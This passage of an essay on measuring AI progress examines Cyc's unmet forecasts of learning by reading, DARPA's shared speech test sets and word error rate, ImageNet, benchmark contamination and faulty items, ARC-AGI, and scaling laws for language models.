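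Lenat and colleagues also described what would count as failure, which few of the programmes in this history did in such detail. In autumn 1985 an average article required dozens of new frames for common sense. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not fall, common sense was harder to contain than they thought. If they still could not complete the first 400 articles after a few years, they would rethink the whole project.

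The Cyc team was less strict about testing whether Cyc was useful. They planned to connect it to expert systems and language programs and see whether those improved. But as long as Cyc was growing, the team could explain any disappointing result by saying that Cyc wasn't yet large enough.

### Forecasts of when Cyc would read

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that under a million frames would significantly improve performance, at a cost of about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They cited three estimates of how many concepts a person knows, all of which came to roughly a million:

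- Cyc's team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted one frame for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages.
- The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour until adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours or so that Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed, that makes 800,000.

The agreement between these estimates is less impressive than it looks, because each depends on a multiplier that someone chose. At 100 frames per article instead of 30, the encyclopedia would require three million frames.

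The target mattered because a program that reached it was expected to learn faster by reading than from people entering knowledge by hand. People enter knowledge at a fairly constant rate, but a program that knows more can understand more of what it reads, so it should learn faster as it grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that about a decade of hand-coding, followed by a decade of learning mainly from language, would produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge. The system would then do research to discover things that no person knew.

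| Forecast | Amount of knowledge | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Under 1 million frames | A significant gain in performance after about a decade of work |
| 1989 | 5 million entries by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994 | Cyc learns mostly by itself and from online texts |
| 1990 | Not given | The project might conclude within five years |

The figures for 1989 come from *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), which reported that Cyc already had about half a million entries. Lenat gave a tongue-in-cheek date of 1 September 1994 for the changeover to learning by reading. The last forecast is from *CYC*, a midterm report (Lenat and Guha, 1990). Between 1987 and 1989 the number needed apparently grew more than fiftyfold, while the date hardly moved. Part of the increase may reflect a change of unit, since one frame can contain many entries.

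Lenat did not claim to be certain of success. He and Feigenbaum called the evidence for finishing the programme that century only "suggestive", and a profile, *Doug Lenat*, quotes him as saying that people should take a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically changing how the world works. Such odds can justify a risky project, but they are hard to reconcile with his statement in 1989 that the changeover was still on schedule.

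### What Cyc reached

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms by 1995. If an axiom is comparable to an entry, the axiom count was a fiftieth of what he had forecast for the end of 1994. He wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" at which Cyc could support learning and language understanding.

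The number of rules kept rising, and *Cyc*, a 2025 critical history by Yuxi Liu, puts the final effort at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years. This is ten times the labour and, before inflation, four times the money forecast in 1987. Learning by reading still had not replaced hand-coding. In 2009, fifteen years after Lenat's joking date, the publication list of Cycorp, the company he founded to continue the work, included a paper for a symposium on learning by reading, about how a system called TextLearner could acquire rules.

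In 1995 Lenat described a working prototype that used Cyc to check databases for violations of common sense, such as employees listed as hired before they were born. Another prototype worked out what a user wanted in a half-finished table and searched several databases for the missing entries. Lenat also wanted Cyc to correct "wooden sock" to "wooden dock" in a sentence about resting bare toes, a mistake that spelling checkers of the time would miss.

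Two decades later, a company called Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and that Cyc should explain why it had chosen each patient. The developers had to add new knowledge and build a new interface. Such work is normal for commercial software, but one might have expected a system that had learned to read to pick up much of the medicine by itself.

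Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among Cyc's other users. It also quotes Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, as saying that techniques rooted in the project have touched most people's lives. These benefits don't show whether Cyc's abilities broadened as its count of rules and facts grew.

### Why the count was hard to read

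Lenat himself called the precise number of assertions "a red herring". He gave the example of occupations, of which Cyc covered about a thousand. It had one general rule that two occupations are usually independent unless one is a type of the other, and about a thousand assertions such as "surgeons are doctors". Writing a separate rule for each combination instead, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have required another million rules and doubled the size of Cyc without adding any knowledge.

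Good organisation could therefore make the count smaller. In the early work on Cyc, the frame for irrigation contained a long description of how people move water to plants. The team moved nearly all of it to a more general frame for transporting things, which could then serve for rain as well. Copying and editing raised the count quickly, whether or not the new entries were worth having. The unit named also varied. Liu's abstract refers to 30 million rules, while the passage of Liu's essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) refers to 30 million assertions. "Paris is in France" is an assertion but not a rule, and a program can draw many more conclusions from a good rule than from a single fact.

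A larger knowledge base also makes it harder to find the right entry. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. At the 100 million inferences a second that ICOT's machines reached, trying them all would take nearly three hours, or more than three months with 30 million entries. In practice a program must ignore almost all of these pairs, and the number of entries doesn't measure how well it chooses which to try.

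Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. By 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded knowledge as the bottleneck, and proposed to postpone work on finding relevant entries until they had a very large knowledge base to study. By 1989 Cyc had two dozen specialised inference methods. By 1995 Lenat's team had given up completeness, the guarantee that the program will find every conclusion that follows from its axioms, to make Cyc faster and let it express more complicated statements. This compromise was sensible, but it meant Cyc could contain all the facts needed to answer a question and still not answer it.

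### Lenat's defence and the language models

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat separated the question of whether a machine can use knowledge at all from the question of whether it can do so quickly enough. He thought logicians had largely answered the first over a century ago, and he believed Cyc had solved the second. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) claim that Cyc can reason in real time in higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties and relations as well as objects.

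Lenat and Marcus argue more broadly that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, while Cyc can list every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge, so a person can audit it. They therefore want to combine the two. This is a reasonable argument for having some explicit knowledge in a system that people must trust, but it differs from the 1987 argument. A program with a thousand rules can be easy to audit even if it has not reached a threshold where it starts to learn by itself.

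In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes that they thought would not come true. In 1995 Lenat gave examples of sentences that he thought statistics could not resolve. If the police arrested demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" means the police; if "they advocated violence", it means the demonstrators. Language models later learned to interpret many such sentences from patterns in text, without hand-written axioms.

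The models partly support the Breadth Hypothesis, because they became much more versatile after training on text about almost everything. But they contradict the further claim that a program could not get started by learning, so people would have to write its first large body of knowledge by hand. Cyc's count measured progress in writing that knowledge by hand.

### What would have shown that Cyc had crossed the threshold

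Lenat defined the changeover as the point when adding knowledge through reading would cost less than having people enter it. This definition was testable in principle. An outside examiner could have chosen articles the team had never seen, let Cyc read half of them, and had people encode the other half. The examiner could then have asked questions that any reader of the articles should be able to answer, and compared the errors and the cost. The forecast would have come true if Cyc did better and kept improving as its staff entered less by hand, which a rise from 10 million assertions to 30 million could not have shown.

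Outsiders could not easily run such a test because they needed access to the full system and to Cycorp's records of how much work had gone into each part. Cycorp released a free subset called OpenCyc, but its failure would not have shown that the full system would fail. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's emphasis on reasoning, describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that its closed nature may explain its lukewarm reception outside the company.

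Liu is harsher, concluding that there is still no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence and that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. Because the system was closed, this lack of evidence counts less against Cyc than a failed public test would. But Cycorp had sought customers for decades, and a program that could educate itself by reading would have been easy to demonstrate and very valuable commercially.

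## Error rates on shared test sets

Cyc's progress was hard to check because the system was closed. In the mid-1980s DARPA took the opposite approach to speech recognition. It gave competing teams the same recordings to learn from, and an outside laboratory chose the test recordings. This approach, called the common task method, spread through most of AI, and the share of answers a program gets wrong became a standard measure of progress.

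### Pierce's two attacks

Much of the pressure for common tests came from John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research set up a committee, chaired by Pierce, to review it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that no computer had translated general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect".

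In January 1954, a program from Georgetown University and IBM produced fluent sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." The committee compared these with four newer programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One program offered the reader both "onion" and "bow" for the same word, and another translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging" because they came from simple or selected text.

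Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, and two of the newer programs were still prototypes. He is right about the programs, but his objection also shows why builders should not choose their own test.

The committee also cited an experiment in which people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. For corrected machine translations, the gaps shrank to 3, 11 and 13 per cent, but the corrections used up most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for corrected machine translation and $33 for contract translators. The committee's recommendations for improving translation began with practical methods of evaluating it.

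According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, although several projects had stopped before it appeared and a few continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation.

In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce accused speech recognition researchers of behaving like mad inventors. He argued that a machine could not transcribe speech in general unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. ARPA started its speech programme two years later anyway. The programme's 1976 tests could not show which approach was best, because the contractors used different tasks.

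When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s, it needed a better answer to Pierce's criticism. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces that answer to Frederick Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. The answer was to have competitors train their programs on the same published examples and have a referee score the programs on a task agreed in advance.

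### The test of March 1987

David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, organised DARPA's first test of speech recognisers on a shared test set. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the arrangements. The contractor BBN wrote 2,200 questions and commands about naval ships, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications", and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them to create a collection called Resource Management. Pallett's laboratory released some of the recordings for training and kept others for the test.

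Carnegie Mellon and BBN received their test recordings in the last week of February. The recordings included 100 sentences from ten speakers for programs that had to work with anyone, and another 100 from four speakers for programs that engineers could train on each person's voice. Three people also visited both sites and read 30 sentences aloud. Two of them were to wait for the program to recognise each sentence before reading the next. The program typically got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

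The rules required teams to count every test sentence, including any that their program rejected, so they could not lower their error rate by leaving out difficult ones. Teams also had to run the test both with and without a grammar, which showed how much the grammar helped.

However, outside control was far from complete. Each team scored its own results with its own software. Both teams also had the text of all 2,200 sentences, and some of their grammars had been fitted to the full set, including the test sentences. Pallett also acknowledged that the rules let teams rerun the test to compare methods, which amounts to training on it and would make the same recordings less useful in future.

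### Word error rate

ARPA's specification of 1971 had counted a sentence as wrong if the program misunderstood it. The new tests counted words. The scorer lines up the program's output with a correct transcript, using as few changes as possible, and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications" and the program returns "List all the cruisers and there identifications". It has inserted "the", substituted "there" for "their" and deleted "fleet". That makes three errors for seven spoken words, an error rate of 43 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if a program inserts enough extra words.

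A computer can calculate this error rate in moments, and people don't have to agree on what a sentence means. But every error counts the same, so a harmless one like writing "there" for "their" counts as much as leaving out "fleet", which might mislead a reader.

How much errors matter depends on what people do with the transcript. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, by Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, describes how the laboratory's tests broadened from transcribing news broadcasts to searching them. In 1998 a search program from the University of Massachusetts scored 0.567 on a scale from 0 to 1 with perfect transcripts, and 0.508, only about a tenth less, with a speech recogniser's transcripts. Errors in the names of people, places and organisations tracked the loss of search quality better than the overall word error rate did.

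### How harder tasks reset the error rate

Researchers reduced the error rate on each task for several years. DARPA then moved to a harder task, and the rate jumped. The table gives the best published results, most of them from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997).

| Task | Early error rate | Later error rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management: questions about ships, read aloud, 1,000 words | About 20% | 3.6% (1991) | 0.1% |
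| Business news, read aloud, unlimited vocabulary | – | 6.6% (1995) | 0.4% |
| Radio and television news | 27% (1995) | 13.5% (1998) | – |
| Switchboard: telephone conversations between strangers | About 67% | 43% (1996) | 4% |

The fall from 20 to 3.6 per cent took only about four years, but the test was fairly easy because its grammar narrowed a program's choice at each point to the equivalent of 60 equally likely words. Without the grammar, the best program got 17 per cent of words wrong. People needed much less help from grammar. When listeners heard meaningless sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", they got 2 per cent of the inserted words wrong.

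After five years DARPA replaced Resource Management with a new collection, which Doddington says added unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech. The best program for business news got 6.6 per cent of words wrong with a good microphone close to the speaker's mouth. With a cheap microphone it got about 24 per cent wrong, whereas a panel of three listeners got less than 1 per cent wrong. The program with a 13.5 per cent error rate on broadcasts ran for about 2,000 times the length of the recording. ARPA had set a computing limit in 1971, but an error rate doesn't measure how much computing a program uses.

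Conversation was harder still. A recogniser that was among the best at newspaper sentences got about 67 per cent of the words wrong in Switchboard conversations. In an experiment that Lippmann reports, people held similar conversations and then read transcripts of them aloud. The word error rate was 52.6 per cent for the conversations and 28.8 per cent for the readings. Since the words were the same, the way people spoke accounted for nearly half the errors in the conversations.

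Computers took until the 2010s to approach human performance at transcribing telephone conversations. Researchers were still using a set of calls that NIST (2000) had first given to five laboratories. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that, on the set's Switchboard calls, Microsoft's system got 5.8 per cent of words wrong and professional transcribers got 5.9 per cent wrong. For calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0 and 11.3 per cent.

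Researchers at IBM hired their own transcribers to check whether speech recognition systems had matched people. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that no system had yet done so on the Switchboard calls and that parity on the calls between friends was "a distant dream". Even a target based on the human error rate depends on who does the transcribing and how carefully.

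The trend in error rates on the Resource Management task was a good guide to the next result on that task, but a poor guide to the first result on a new one. Someone extrapolating the trend in 1991 could reasonably have expected speech recognition to be nearly solved, but recognising ordinary conversation took another 25 years.

### ImageNet

Computer vision researchers adopted shared test sets on a large scale with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran an annual contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per image, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

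| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best error rate | 28% | 26% | 16% | 12% | 7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

A researcher who had practised on the ImageNet categories got about 5 per cent wrong. The large drop in error in 2012 came from a neural network built at the University of Toronto, and within two years almost every serious entrant was using one. Neural networks had the lowest error rate as soon as researchers had enough images and computing power to train them. The contest was therefore better at identifying a method that would later succeed than ARPA's pass mark for speech, which Dragon would have failed.

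### What common tests did well

The most obvious benefit of shared test sets was that they made results comparable, which figures in LIPS often were not. Two teams that transcribed the same recordings could quickly settle which had done better. The evaluator could also keep people from reading too much into small differences. In 1998 IBM had the lowest error rate on broadcasts, but a statistical test found no significant difference between its result and those of groups in France and Cambridge.

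Shared test sets also made failure visible. Nobody could present an error rate of 67 per cent on Switchboard as a success, and researchers could see from it where work was needed.

The method also helped to keep funding coming. Linguists cited by Raji and colleagues recall that researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Major breakthroughs remained rare, but a programme manager could show his superiors a lower error rate each year. A common test also avoided much of Kahn and Cooper's argument over targets with set dates, because DARPA could measure progress without first predicting how fast it would come.

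### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

A team's score on a test set can improve by luck, without any cheating and without a better program. The speaker-independent test of March 1987 contained 836 words. If a program's true error rate is 10 per cent and its errors are independent, the standard error of its score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 836), or about one percentage point. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of this program that are all equally good and make unrelated errors. The lowest error rate among the 20 will be about 8 per cent on average, so the team will typically report an improvement of about two points although the program is no better than before.

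Competition organisers limit tuning to the test set by hiding the answers and restricting the number of attempts, which gives competitors a reason to evade the limit. In 2015, the ImageNet organisers found that researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had used many accounts to submit far more entries than the rules allowed.

Targets also shape what people study. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms from two standard data sets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She added that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but is too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

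There is evidence that reusing a test set distorts results less than one might expect. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested existing programs on new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attributed to slightly harder images rather than to years of competition on the old set. Programs that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, so the rankings were largely reliable even though the scores overstated accuracy on new photographs.

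Error rates on shared test sets are a less sound guide to performance on different kinds of material. Lippmann noted that recognisers developed for one collection of speech usually did worse on others. More than twenty years later, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) reported in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even systems with impressive benchmark results struggled to generalise across uses.

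### Contaminated and faulty items

A test is contaminated if the program was trained on its questions or answers. The grammars of 1987 were an early example, and Switchboard had a milder version of the problem, because most speakers in its test calls also appear in the training recordings. Contamination is much harder to prevent with language models, because companies train them on a large part of the public internet, where anyone may have posted the test.

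Test sets can also contain faulty items, as SWE-bench Verified has. It consists of 500 reported bugs and requested changes from real software projects. A model edits the program, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which models had often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

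OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole set. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of all 500. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a model that solved every problem from its description would score about 84 per cent, and could score higher only by guessing or remembering details that the description left out. The real ceiling is less definite because a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions, but near the top of the scale a higher score may reflect better memory.

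Faults on this scale matter much less when scores are low. If one model solves 20 per cent of the problems and another solves 50, a few dozen bad tests will not reverse their order. The benchmark could have been useful for years before its faults outweighed the differences between models. Writing new problems and keeping them private also reduces contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes.

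### Can a finite test represent general ability?

Raji and colleagues make a more fundamental objection. They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability resemble the museum in the children's book from which they take their title, and that adding more tasks will not help. In the book, Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms follow no system and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

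Their example from language is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down largely by practical criteria such as licences and file formats. The remaining tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences in English. A high score shows that a program can do those tasks, but no theory of language connects them to understanding in general. Microsoft nevertheless called its 2021 result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

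ImageNet has similar gaps. In its 2011 version, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. Raji and colleagues contrast these benchmarks with DARPA's original tests, which used tasks that somebody wanted done. They would reserve tests for such well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a program's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

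This is right about GLUE, but some inferences from a finite test are sound. A driving examiner who watches a candidate for half an hour can reasonably infer how they will drive on roads they have never visited. The inference works because the examiner chooses the route and because people who can park and merge in one town can usually do so in another. Making the same inference about a program requires evidence that its abilities carry over in a similar way.

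Low error rates on a shared test set often do not predict general ability. Roitblat's main objection to benchmarks, in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), is that success on a test doesn't reveal whether the program used a general method or one that works only on that test. Vocabulary is a fair clue to a child's intelligence, partly because children pick up words while learning other things, but a designer can give a computer the dictionary. Roitblat concludes that benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring general intelligence, which goes too far. A high score can't prove that the method is general, but it can make this more likely if the questions are unlike anything the program has practised.

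### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to build such a test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argued that only the second is intelligence. Developers can obtain almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. Deep Blue, which could play nothing but chess, is an example. In simplified form, his measure is the average over many tasks of

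(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder the more a task differs from what the system has prepared for. If two students get the same mark in Spanish, one after a month of study and without knowing Italian, the other after a year, the first has shown more intelligence in this sense.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A puzzle might show three grids of scattered shapes, each paired with a grid containing only the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, and solving one takes only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the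 rules.

| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in a 2020 contest | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Under 5% at release | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% at release (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a nearly perfect score on the first version of ARC-AGI, which did not predict a high score on the third. The model scored 98 per cent on the first version, a set of puzzles designed to measure general learning ability, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. A preview of the same model scored 0.37 per cent on the third version, a set of games designed for the same purpose, according to *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests. People can solve all of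 the games.

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a game.

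OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence, and it treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. That lower score is the fair comparison with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but the higher one better estimates what a customer could achieve with the model and OpenAI's software together. Using the software is no less legitimate than letting a person take notes, provided that it contains no hints about the games. But because the software can add 37 points, it is hard to say how intelligent the model itself is.

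Neither score measures Chollet's ratio. Calculating it requires knowing how much relevant experience went into the model, and companies don't publish their training data. Companies can also train models on the public examples and generate thousands more like them. ARC-AGI therefore measures skill at unfamiliar puzzles, and its designers rely on secret, novel puzzles to limit relevant experience.

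### What a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores can stop being useful well below 100 per cent if the items that systems still fail are faulty, as with SWE-bench Verified.

If the items are sound and the program had not seen them, saturation shows that a computer can do those tasks under those conditions, which can be enough to refute a confident claim. Pierce doubted that a machine could transcribe speech without a native speaker's grasp of language, and the Switchboard results are strong evidence against that view. Saturation doesn't show how much better the system could do on harder items, just as a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees can't distinguish 41 from 60.

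A low error rate on a shared test set also does not establish that a broader problem is nearly solved. Speech recognition programs had almost mastered questions about ships when they still got two-thirds of the words in a telephone call wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost mastered Chollet's first puzzles when it still failed nearly all of his games. In both cases, the new test's designers had deliberately chosen tasks that existing programs did badly, so a low first score was expected and did not mean that the earlier progress was worthless.

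The time between a new test's release and its saturation may be more informative than any one score. Systems needed more than five years to approach the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, the best comparable score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in less than six months. Part of that speed probably comes from companies targeting a famous test, and each attempt now uses more money and computing power. Still, if developers had to build a separate skill for every test, progress would be unlikely to speed up so much each time. To find out how much of the gain is general, an examiner would have to test the same models, without further training, on a kind of task that no company had known to prepare for.

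## Training compute, combined benchmark scores and task length

Companies can now saturate a new benchmark within months, so anyone following AI over several years needs a measure that lasts longer. Researchers mostly use three: the computation that goes into training a model, a combined score from many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. All three have risen fairly steadily, which makes them easy to extrapolate, but it is harder to establish how well they predict what models do outside the tests.

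### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 1/7, its loss is ln 7, or about 1.95. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 7 here.

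Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute. Their formulas allow the loss to approach zero, which can't be right, because nobody can always guess the next word. Later researchers added a constant, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes as the entropy of natural text, the part that no model could predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the resulting law as

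L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, L∞ is the floor, and researchers fit A and α to the results of many training runs. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which removes only 11 per cent of it. Halving that part takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The gains are small but regular, so a company can train several small models, draw a line through their losses and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it.

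Compute depends on the other two quantities. A common approximation, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also uses, is C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens. A company with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that covers both choices:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

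The table applies it to two of DeepMind's models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from. The formula predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size would do better with about the same compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla to test this, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every benchmark the team tried. But the exact formula is less reliable than the general pattern. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this kind of formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

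### From loss to ability

Companies can predict loss accurately. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. The formula gives a perplexity of about 6.9 for Chinchilla and 7.3 for Gopher, a difference of about 5 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, Chinchilla scored about 67.5 per cent and Gopher about 60, so Chinchilla made almost a fifth fewer mistakes. The loss formula could not have provided that figure, which required giving the models the test.

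A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text. If only one token in 10,000 belongs to a sum, the model can learn arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. Many tasks also require a series of correct steps, so steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in performance on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in only 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it completes them in 82 per cent.

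OpenAI's researchers predicted how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but they reported that some abilities remained hard to foresee. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given its odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Scaling laws don't show how much compute a model needs to do a particular job, so a forecaster who wants to know when a model will be able to do it must estimate that amount separately, as Cotra tried to do with biological anchors.

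### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument that more computation will keep making AI more capable is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly try to build what they know about a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually someone overtakes them with a general method, usually search or learning, that can use far more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he expects general methods to keep outperforming the alternatives.

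Much of this history supports Sutton, and Cyc may be the clearest case. But his account of speech recognition is too simple. Harpy, which passed ARPA's test in the 1970s, used a handwritten grammar and less computing than its rivals, yet Sutton presents the competition as a victory for statistical methods that did more computation. He is right that statistical methods eventually took over. But a funder can't use his lesson to predict how long that will take, or to recognise the winning method while it still performs worse than its rivals.

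The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in "A Better Lesson" (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. People also had to collect and label the photographs. Sutton's supporters can reply that such an assumption is far more general than a rule about whiskers. That seems right, but the lesson then becomes a matter of how general the built-in assumptions are.

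### One score from many benchmarks

Training compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. To track capabilities over a long period, researchers have to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have forecast the scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

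Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the tests with item-response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope *a*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

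A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known scores together.

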